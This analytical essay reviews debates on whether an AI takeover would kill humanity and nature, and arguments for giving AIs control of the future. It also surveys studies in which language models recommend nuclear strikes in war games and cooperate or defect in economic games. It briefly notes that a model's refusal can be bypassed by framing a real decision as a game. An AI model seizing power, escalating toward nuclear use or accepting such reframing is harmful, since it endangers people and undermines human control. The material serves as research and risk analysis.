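Human rulers sometimes want others to suffer. Davidson regards sadism and revenge as mainly human dangers, because an AI with strange goals would have no reason to torture anyone and developers will try not to reward cruelty. A commenter added envy, religious doctrine, ideas of justice and the defence of hierarchy as other human motives for hurting people. An AI that learned from human writing could still pick up some of these motives, but causing pain, unlike gaining resources, does not help to achieve most goals.

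If extreme suffering is worse than death, a small chance of a sadistic ruler can outweigh a large chance of an indifferent one. Suppose killing everyone counts as 100 units of harm and permanent mass torture as 10,000. A 2% chance of torture is then an expected harm of 200 units, twice that of certain extinction. For someone who thinks nothing is worse than extinction, the same 2% chance adds at most 2 units.

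Most human rulers need other people. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that beyond food and safety, most of what people want concerns others, whether love, admiration or fear. The commenter added that a ruler can't have any of these if everyone is dead. Almost no competent person wants humanity to become extinct, but an AI with unpredictable goals could easily have one that led to extinction.

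A critic answered that this confuses what rulers want with what they have had to tolerate. Hitler protected his inner circle while murdering millions, but he also needed other people's cooperation to stay in power. With AI to do the work and the fighting, a similar ruler could kill nearly everyone and replace them with whatever he preferred. The critic also thought that AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than human ones, so such a ruler might not spare people even for company. The first commenter still expected most people to want other humans. The historical record can't resolve this disagreement, because every past ruler needed other people.

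AI takeover and human takeover also differ in how easily people could recover. A human dictator sleeps, ages and can die. He may also have a change of heart, or his heirs may be better. Davidson replied that a dictator would ask a superintelligent AI how to make the regime permanent, and others suggested that the AI could extend the ruler's life and prevent assassination. Human rule is easier to escape only if the technology that enables the takeover doesn't also remove these limits. The two kinds of takeover are also harder to distinguish if the ruler relies on AI to observe, advise and act, because he would have to trust it with nearly everything.

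Davidson also places great weight on competence. An AI able to seize the world would probably avoid foolish mistakes, such as mishandling a threat or releasing a dangerous technology. He notes that a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them equally well, so this argument counts only against rulers who ignore that advice. Competence also makes an agent with bad goals more dangerous. One commenter thought that people are scarier than AI at any given level of power, but that AI could reach levels no person can.

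### Would an indifferent AI leave people alone?

An AI could kill people without hating them. *But why would the AI kill us?*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an AI that does not care about people or other living things. Such an AI could use the energy in living matter. It could also surround the sun with collectors to take its energy, and then the Earth would freeze. People might also build a rival superintelligence, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever.

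One reply is that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares answers that cows survive because people cannot yet turn their matter into something more useful. Horses were also useful until people had cars, and then their numbers fell sharply. Many of the remaining horses survive because people like them. Similarly, an AI might trade with people until it could build better trading partners out of the same materials.

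The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares's post, agreed that an AI takeover might well kill billions of people but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%. He estimated that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping the Earth fit for people might delay its expansion by about a month. He argued that because sparing people would require so little, even a very slight preference for keeping them alive would be enough to save them. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people already spend far more than that on protecting nature or honouring gods they don't believe in.

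Christiano was more worried about other causes of death. If several AIs fought one another, a few days' advantage could decide the war, so an AI that slowed down to spare people could lose. A relatively weak AI might kill many people to win control, or carry out a threat to be believed. An AI might also dislike people, or want the Earth in particular as a site for computers. These dangers don't depend on an AI being completely indifferent to people, and the first two arise before it has overwhelming power.

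Soares replied that his post covers only an AI that is completely indifferent, and that he thinks giving an AI even a little concern for people is nearly as hard as giving it fully good values. He also warned that an AI might care about something resembling people rather than people themselves. It could then replace people with an improved version, much as a person who loved nature but hated animal suffering might want to redesign the wildlife.

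The argument from resources is convincing for an AI with exactly zero concern for people, and Christiano's figures show how much its conclusion depends on that condition. The main disagreement is over whether training on human data would leave an AI with a small amount of concern, and whether that concern would be for actual people. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still calls everyone's death overwhelmingly more likely. It compares the book's title to a warning shouted at a friend about to drink poison, which is justified even if a doctor might conceivably save them. But it gives no probability, and the comparison assumes that AI is as reliably deadly as poison.

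### Cooperation, avoidance and indifference in nature

Biology suggests a more hopeful answer. Powerful creatures often live alongside weaker ones with different goals without wiping them out, and the two tend to settle into cooperation, avoidance or indifference.

Cooperation can arise even between enemies. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves drive off other predators. The wolves leave the young alone because hunting near the herd helps them catch more rodents. People could kill most bees but protect them because they pollinate crops. Likewise, an AI might find it cheaper to employ people for some jobs, such as searching for a rare plant in rough terrain, than to build robots for every job.

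People often avoid fights in which they would lose more than they gain. Divers swim away from jellyfish, and rival drug gangs often divide a market instead of fighting to the death. People are indifferent to most other species, such as plankton. An AI interested only in mathematics might be as indifferent to human life.

On this view, greater intelligence doesn't change the odds, because it would make it easier for an AI to destroy people but also easier to avoid them or work with them. People don't trade with ants, partly because they can't talk to them, but an AI could talk to people.

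This last step does not follow, because reducing the resources that two options require can change which one requires less. Suppose that destroying a rival takes 100 units of resources and avoiding it takes 10, so a sensible agent avoids it. If new technology cuts those amounts to 1 and 2, destruction takes fewer resources than avoidance. New technology could equally well favor avoidance. Greater capability on its own therefore gives no reason to expect the old proportions of war and peace to continue.

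The examples from nature also make a poor reference class. Most pairs of species hardly affect each other, so counting them makes harmful contact look rare. The cases where a powerful species wants the land or energy that a weaker one needs are more relevant. For example, people who clear a rainforest kill the animals there, usually without having anything against them. Looking only at living species also leaves out those that didn't survive contact with people.

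Still, the biological examples are good evidence against the assumption that different goals always lead to war. They are most relevant to an AI that is not yet strong enough to ignore resistance, because even a weaker opponent can do serious damage in a war. But Christiano expects that this is also when an AI would be most tempted to kill in order to win. Whether it fought or bargained would depend on how confident it was of winning and whether it believed people would keep a bargain.

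### Would nature survive without people?

After a nuclear war that killed everyone, forests would probably grow over the ruins, because nothing would be left to stop them. An AI that killed everyone would still be there, using the sunlight, land and minerals that living things need, and it could expand much faster than they could adapt. There are about 12 million tonnes of rock and metal beneath each square metre of the Earth's surface, so an AI trying to get as much material as possible might eventually take the planet apart.

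Nature could outlast people in some cases. An AI might value wild places but not people, perhaps because its training included a simple goal of conservation. Or it might kill people only because they could switch it off, and have no reason to harm anything else. People might also use AI to design a disease that killed everyone. If no machines could keep running without people, nature would then recover much as it would after a nuclear war.

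In one online debate on the question, one participant put the chance that nature would survive an AI that had killed everyone below 0.1%, and another put it at about 1%. The second participant put the chance in the tens of percent if the AI killed most people but kept a few alive. An AI willing to use a few resources to preserve some people would often be willing to preserve some animals and plants too. These estimates are guesses, but they suggest that nature's survival is closely tied to people's.

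Van Belle gives a reason for hope similar to Revkin's, which is that a superintelligence might keep older species in case they have abilities or experiences it can't reproduce. He rates his confidence in this principle as high, but describes such ratings as subjective and meant to invite discussion. He is equally confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs above those of humans. The two principles conflict when the AI wants land that a forest occupies, and he doesn't say which would prevail.

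People are therefore not necessarily more destructive than an AI when the harm is measured in species. Suppose that there are about 8 million species and a 10% chance that an AI would destroy them all. The expected loss is 800,000 species, slightly fewer than the roughly one million that the UN's biodiversity assessment considered threatened by people. Someone who cares mainly about other species still has reason to want people to do less damage, but would be taking a huge risk by hoping for an AI to replace humanity.

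### How the verdict depends on the moral standard

The arguments so far have mostly judged AI by human values. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief online posts, Barnett calls the preference for human values largely arbitrary from an impartial standpoint. People respect the rights of adults whose values they strongly dislike, and accept that their children will shape the future with values of their own. Barnett would give AIs legal rights and some control of the future for the same reasons, even if they didn't share human goals.

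Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, also doubt that developers should aim AI at human preferences, since humanity includes sociopaths and sadists. That is a good reason not to copy every human preference, but it doesn't show that an AI whose training went wrong would have better ones.

The cause of human extinction matters most on an impartial view. If an asteroid killed everyone, there might never be another civilisation on Earth, whereas AIs that killed everyone might go on to build one. A total utilitarian therefore couldn't assume that AIs killing everyone would mean losing the whole future, and would have to consider how much well-being the AIs would have or create. Someone who values the human species for its own sake would consider both events equally final. Someone who cares most about people alive now would consider both terrible mainly because billions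 would die.

Defenders of the impartial view also compare AI with the next generation. Everyone alive today will die, and the people who replace them will have somewhat different values. One difference is that children don't normally kill their parents, though a gradual, peaceful handover to AI would avoid that objection. Another is that future people will share human biology and much of today's culture, so their values will probably stay closer to ours than an AI's would.

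A simple model shows why that closeness matters. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values and humans hold 1,000 of them, including yours. If people share the future equally among their values, yours get one part in 1,000. If an AI's values are a random selection from the million, yours will probably not be included, so their expected share is only one part in a million. On these assumptions, human control is 1,000 times better for you.

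The model's result depends on the assumption that an AI's values would be random. AIs learn from human writing, so their values may be close to ours. If an AI were equally likely to have humanity's values or random ones, your expected share would be about one part in 2,000, half of what it would be under human control. To prefer the AI, you would have to think it more likely than people to hold your values. Some utilitarians do, partly because most people would rather leave wild animals alone even if many of them suffer.

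Ryan Greenblatt has raised a different objection to this optimism. He expects well-being to depend less on how many people want to create it than on how cheaply they can do so. Suppose that 90% of wealth belongs to people who compete for status and 10% to people who want to fill the universe with good lives. The first group might spend its money on beautiful land or famous stars, leaving most of the computing power for the second group to buy cheaply. If the good lives are digital, the second group could then create most of the value. The same could happen under AI rule, but only if some of the AIs in charge had the goal of creating good lives.

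The comparison with children may also be too favorable to AI. Companies are human creations too, but few people would want an automated soft-drinks firm to spread through the galaxy in pursuit of profit. Such an AI might be conscious, and mistreating it would then be wrong, but deserving protection would not make it fit to rule. Companies could make this distinction even harder to see by designing AIs to win people's sympathy.

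In a 2018 essay, Christiano proposed a test for whether an AI would be a good successor. An AI passes if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and the gamble's better outcome is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.9, so the successor's future has to be worth more than 0.9. This standard is demanding, because an AI that did less harm than people have done could easily fail it by creating little of value.

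He thought some AIs with goals of their own might pass, such as one descended from a simulated civilisation that had evolved much as ours did. He guessed roughly that leaving the future to AIs with their own goals would recover about 25% of the value lost by failing to build an AI that shares human goals, though he said further thought might move this to 0% or above 90%. Given this uncertainty, he still preferred an AI that people could direct, because they could hand over control later if they decided that was best, but might not be able to regain it from an AI that had taken it.

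Delaying advanced AI also has a downside for people alive today. Barnett has pointed out that about 68 million people a year will die over the coming decade, or 680 million in all, which is about 8% of humanity. If advanced AI could have saved all of them, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 8 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. Cutting the risk from 2% to 1% would fall far short. However, AI could not save everyone from the first day, so the threshold is lower, and it is lower still if we also count the future people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

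## War games played by language models and by people

Arguments about how an AI would use power rest mostly on guesses, but researchers can use war games to observe what language models choose when prompted to act as leaders or advisers in a crisis. A war game is a staged conflict in which players make decisions and a referee or fixed rules determine the results.

### The same crisis for experts and models

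Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, made the most direct comparison between people and language models. They gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis near Taiwan, and had three OpenAI models, now well out of date, play it separately. Players advised the American president. In the first move, they decided when a carrier group could fire on Chinese militia boats and whether it could use a new AI weapon. In the second, they chose how to respond after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Nuclear weapons were not among the options.

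The researchers compared how often experts and models chose each of 21 actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The comparison could still have missed moderate differences, because the margin of error is about 14 percentage points when half of 48 teams choose an action.

The models were sometimes less warlike than the experts. All three were more likely to order the ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon, though only to pick targets. The overall score was the number of aggressive actions minus the number of calming ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to the experts' score if they first wrote out a discussion among the team, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as the discussion got longer.

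The experts were also less likely than the models to act aggressively in the second move after a calming first move. They did so 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human figure could plausibly be as low as 50% or as high as 78%, so only the gaps with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are large enough to mean much.

Each model had to imitate a whole team of people, and it did this poorly. The team members hardly ever disagreed. Describing all of them as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change what the team did. The scores therefore probably reflect the models' own tendencies more than any skill at predicting people.

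### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a war game centred on nuclear weapons and played only by language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

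In each turn a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal did not have to match the action, so a model could signal restraint while attacking. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. Payne gave each action a number, such as 450 for a tactical (battlefield) nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out strategic nuclear war, but showed the models only descriptions. The side that took the higher action generally gained territory, and a side with a big enough lead won the game.

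Payne also added accidents. Once a side's action reached the level of hinting at nuclear use, the action had a 5% to 15% chance of rising by one to three rungs. Only that side knew the rise was unintended.

Payne counts tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and strategic threats, meaning threats of nuclear attack on cities, in 16 (76%). The first figure includes every game in which at least one side took an action numbered 450 or higher. Two of these actions, 850 and 950, are threats that don't involve firing anything. Payne mentions three occasions when a side threatened a strategic strike before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three different games, and nobody went on to use a weapon in any of them, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games (81%).

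The paper also gives another, easily confused 95% figure, which is the share of games in which both sides signalled possible nuclear use. The 95% in King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, refers to tactical nuclear use.

The share of games that include nuclear use can also be much higher than the share of decisions that do. A critic on LessWrong noted in *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* that actions at or above the tactical level made up at most 11% of any model's choices. Games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 10% chance of crossing the nuclear line, 96% of games would include at least one crossing.

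| Model | Games at 450 or above | Games at 850 or above | Games that reached strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model took part 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so one appearance shifts a model's percentages by about 7 points. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) notes that Payne did not use the companies' top-tier models.

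The rates depended heavily on deadlines. Nine games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a stated deadline, at which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in 17% of its open-ended games but in all of its deadline games. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won 75% of its deadline games. Claude won all its open-ended games against other models but only a third of those with deadlines. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training discouraged escalation, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this effect.

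But the deadline games also had more frightening briefings, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the deadlines. According to one briefing, the enemy might launch within hours and the side that struck first would probably survive. According to another, the nuclear taboo existed for good reason, but a country facing annihilation had to consider every option.

Three games reached strategic war, but only Gemini deliberately chose it, on the fourth turn of the game about an imminent enemy launch. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of the other games and tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule raised both to strategic war. The LessWrong critic objected that accidents could only make an action more aggressive and that they happened 46 times in 21 games.

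In 86% of games, there was at least one accident, in which the simulation overrode a model's choice. Jacobs, in the press article *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, mistakenly took this to mean that the models had gone beyond what their own reasoning recommended.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of choices. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, describes this refusal to give ground as perhaps the most alarming result.

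The rules make this result less surprising. The briefings warned that backing down would bring disaster, the player who chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and civilian deaths carried no penalty. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost. Even so, no player accepted defeat, though any of them could have done so to spare the imaginary population.

Using nuclear weapons rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 18% of actions at 450 or above, according to the main text of Payne's paper, or after 4 of 28 (14%), according to an appendix.

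No people played, so the results can't show whether these models were more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. Payne contrasts the models with leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but those leaders were not in a game whose rules rewarded escalation. He also acknowledges that the human record may be partly luck, since nobody has seen how leaders would act under enough pressure.

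### Thousands of single decisions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with separate questions instead of long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model advised and added sentences about threats or official opinion, producing 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

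In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or it could recommend threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Models recommended threatening or using nuclear force in anywhere from 8% of answers (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM), and both of these models are Chinese. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

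The models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. All five runs of a model agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a government could get very different advice by asking the same question twice. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

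The rate of nuclear threats or use also varied with the country being advised. Averaged over the eight models, it was 31% for North Korea and about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes referred to those policies. In a sample of answers, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

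Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not always show it on other questions. Claude, for example, refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Some refusals may have occurred because the models had few options to choose from. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of arms control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions.

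### Asking in Japanese

In Touchent's (2026) *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, against Beta, which does not. The prompt supplies nine rounds of rising tension, and the model decides only the last one. A launch always destroys Beta and wins at once, with no possible retaliation. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect to win. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality.

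Touchent ran each of nine models 30 times in each of several conditions. When Alpha was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of English runs and in no Japanese runs. When neither side was ahead, it did so in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. Gemini Pro 3.1 recommended launching in 53% of English runs and 13% of Japanese runs when Alpha was ahead, but in every run in both languages in the other situations. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended launching in most runs in every language.

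To find out why, Touchent separated the language of the prompt from the language in which the model had to write its analysis. These are Sonnet's launch rates when Alpha was already winning:

| Language of the prompt | Analysis in English | Analysis in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The language of the analysis mattered most. Sonnet's Japanese analyses often mentioned a moral cost or millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. In the original English runs, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 cases where it used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. The moral language may have led Sonnet to hold back, or something else may have caused both. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on the victims, but could not inspect the training data to check this.

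Instructing Sonnet to write out its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. That increase is larger than many of the differences between models that other researchers have reported.

### Why the rates are so different

All three tests of nuclear decisions included GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Test | Decision | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from five options | Under 2% of answers |
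| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns as a leader | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Up to 12–20 turns, with certain defeat if behind at the end | 100% of games |
| Touchent, in English | One final move that wins without retaliation | 100% of answers |

Payne's percentages may include games in which a player only threatened to attack cities. The rate of nuclear use is higher in games than in single questions partly because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. If a player had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use at each of 31 decisions, 45% of games would include at least one use.

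Length alone does not explain it, though. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had older models run eight countries for 14 turns. The models tended to escalate and build up arms, but rarely used nuclear weapons. Payne's game had two rivals, and territory usually went to whichever escalated more. In Touchent's test, launching was the best move in every case, so a model that launched may have been following instructions well rather than being aggressive.

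Small changes in wording can also affect models' decisions. The sentences that Jensen and colleagues added about threats to national survival and possible nuclear strikes raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by up to 8.3 percentage points but had little effect on most models. Shrivastava and colleagues, in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), found that rewording a prompt, or simply running it again, could change decisions even when models wrote them in their own words rather than picked them from a list.

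Newer models' decisions can still depend heavily on which country is named. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to use a non-nuclear strike to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 0 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 21 when they came from a fictional country and 27 when they were Chinese. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern. A model's decisions about invented countries may therefore be a poor guide to its decisions about real ones.

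Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate partly because of their training data. Public writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies. Doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear powers with AI players, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause is still unknown.

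### What people choose in games and surveys

The political scientist Reid Pauly studied declassified records of war games that American officials played during the Cold War and found the players generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues cite research by John Emery on early military games, in which replacing human players with computer models made play more "rational" but led to more nuclear use. Those computer models worked nothing like today's language models, so this result is weak evidence of how language models would behave.

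In 1983, an American war game called Proud Prophet ended with about half a billion simulated deaths, according to the strategist Paul Bracken. People, like language models, can also respond differently to the same scenario. In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes a later exercise in which Russia fired a low-yield nuclear weapon during a war over a Baltic state. One group of senior American officials chose a conventional response, while a more senior group chose a nuclear strike on Belarus.

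These cases don't provide a human rate to compare with Payne's 95%. Many games with human players also have other purposes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, for example, used players with at least ten years of national security experience to study how AI might affect crisis decisions. The rules, starting crisis and available weapons differ between games, so even a careful count of human nuclear use would not be directly comparable with results from a model's game.

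Ordinary people have been much more willing to approve nuclear strikes than the absence of such strikes since 1945 might suggest. In a 2013 study, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist group's nuclear weapons laboratory. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about 51% did. This shift was larger than any that Jensen and colleagues got by adding sentences to a prompt, though the change in the facts was also larger.

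In a later survey, Sagan and Valentino described a hypothetical war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would kill two million civilians but spare about 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60% of the Americans surveyed said they would approve of the strike. These surveys are the best evidence against the assumption that people generally share a firm taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Public opinion can influence the people who launch nuclear weapons. In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite earlier experiments in which members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public supported it. Their own survey asked 800 British people about their response to Russian nuclear threats, not about their approval of nuclear strikes.

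Models tend to give acceptable answers, so researchers have also surveyed them indirectly. In a list experiment, one group sees a list of statements and reports only how many it approves of, while another group does the same with a list that includes one extra, sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, the estimated approval of the sensitive statement is 30%. *Hidden Topics* (2026) used this method and found some approval of a first nuclear strike in both Claude Sonnet and Gemini, although it was Gemini's weakest result among the controversial policies. These results don't show that either model would choose a first strike in a crisis.

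### Decisions without consequences

*Wargames as Data* (2023) warns that survey respondents may not weigh pros and cons carefully because they face almost no consequences for their answers. War games engage people more than surveys do, but players can still take risks they wouldn't take if their own cities were in danger. Both methods probably overstate how readily human leaders would use nuclear weapons, though nobody knows by how much.

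The difference between a game and reality may be smaller for a model than for a person, because a model receives both as text and has no city or family to lose. Tong Zhao, a Princeton researcher quoted by Jacobs, suggests that models may not understand stakes as people do. If so, a model's conduct in games could be a better guide to its conduct in reality than a person's conduct in games is to theirs.

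However, models do react to signs that a question is serious. Touchent found that several refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic board game. Games may therefore overstate how often models would recommend a strike when asked openly. But anyone could get around a refusal by describing a real decision as a game.

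Payne's result should only slightly change a forecaster's estimate of the chance that models are more willing than human leaders to use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Suppose the forecaster starts at 50%. If Payne's rules would produce his result 95% of the time when models are more willing and 80% of the time when they are not, the new estimate is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. The estimate would rise much more if human teams played by the same rules and rarely used a nuclear weapon.

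AI is also unlikely to make nuclear decisions alone in the near future. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which presents a benchmark the company helped build, says that AI should not make them, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control. The more immediate danger is that a model's advice makes officials more willing to threaten or strike. Games that combine people and AI are better for studying this. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), people represented NATO members against a Russian side run by AI, which put effective pressure on them. But its designers had given the AI Russian priorities to follow, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do on its own.

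Jensen and colleagues recommend giving their scenarios to human experts, which would supply the missing comparison between models and people. They have not yet done so, partly because experts disagree so much that the sample would have to be large. The models also rarely choose actual nuclear use, so small differences are hard to detect. Researchers would need about 1,100 independent answers each from models and people to distinguish reliably between a 2% rate in models and a 4% rate in people. If each expert answered once, that would require roughly five times as many experts as Lamparth and colleagues recruited.

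## Experiments on cooperation, honesty and cheating

Nobody seems to have run Payne's nuclear game with human players, but economists have tested people for decades in simpler games played for small sums. Researchers now give many of the same games to language models. The harm in these games is slight, usually a few points or cents lost by another player, but they have human results to compare the models with, which most war games lack.

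### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the usual scoring, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each instead of 3.

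In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another who has no say. In a public goods game, players can put points into a shared pot, which grows before everyone gets an equal share. If there are four players and each point in the pot gives every player 0.4 points, a contribution of 10 points earns the group 16 but returns only 4 to the contributor.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) collects typical human results from earlier research. People cooperate in 20% to 50% of prisoner's dilemma choices and give away about 28% of the money in the dictator game. In public goods games they contribute about half their points at first, but only about 15% by the tenth round.

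### How recent models play

Early results were encouraging. In a 2024 PNAS paper, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared versions of ChatGPT with tens of thousands of people in a set of such games. They could not statistically distinguish GPT-4's play from a randomly chosen person's. Where the chatbots differed from the average person, they tended to be more generous and cooperative.

Newer models vary widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, according to earlier research that Affonso cites.

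Cooperation rates also changed greatly between versions. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A company that upgrades its software could therefore unknowingly replace a cooperative negotiator with a selfish one.

The comparison with people is weaker than it appears from these figures, because a model's cooperation rate depends on its opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 and the other leading models played only against fixed computer strategies, some of which always defected. Opus cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent had cooperated, but less than 5% of the time after a defection. Against different opponents, its overall rate could have been almost anywhere between those two figures.

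The last round gives a somewhat fairer comparison, because nobody can punish a player who defects then. People cooperate in about 10% to 20% of last rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57%, while Gemini 3 Pro never did, although it had cooperated more than half the time in every earlier round. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not have considered that the game was ending. Claude may also have kept copying its opponents' previous moves.

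Bin Tareaf tested 12 smaller models that anyone can download. None cooperated at a typical human rate in the prisoner's dilemma, where ten cooperated more than 70% of the time and two less than 10%. None matched people in the dictator game either. In the public goods game, eight of 11 models started by contributing about as much as people do, but none finished at the human level. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start.

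Punishment made some of these models less cooperative. In one version of the public goods game, players could spend a point to take three from another player. Human groups tend to contribute more when they have this option, but contributions fell in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare. The typical model spent 2.5 points per player per round on punishment. Including the points taken from the targets, this destroyed about 10 points per player, half of what each received at the start of a round.

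### When cooperation stops paying

Payne, who designed the nuclear game, had earlier studied cooperation among models. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made almost 32,000 decisions. The models played against one another and against simple computer strategies. The players knew the probability that a match would end after each round.

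That probability determines whether cooperating or defecting earns more points. Suppose an opponent cooperates until you defect, and then always defects. If the chance of another round is d, always cooperating earns an average of 3/(1 − d) points and always defecting earns 5 + d/(1 − d). Always cooperating earns more if d is above 0.5. The table shows these averages, which ignore the tournament's 30-round limit, alongside what two of the models did.

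| Chance of ending after each round | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini almost stopped cooperating when cooperation no longer improved its score, while OpenAI's model cooperated even more. Each tournament had five phases, and players that scored well got more copies in the next phase. In the tournament with the shortest matches, OpenAI's model had disappeared by the third phase, and by the end 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini. Customers who choose the AI agents that make the most profit could drive out cooperative ones in the same way.

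Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's entry in the final tournament, cooperated 96% of the time and was the most forgiving. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and all the models they tested are now old, so the differences between developers may not apply to current models.

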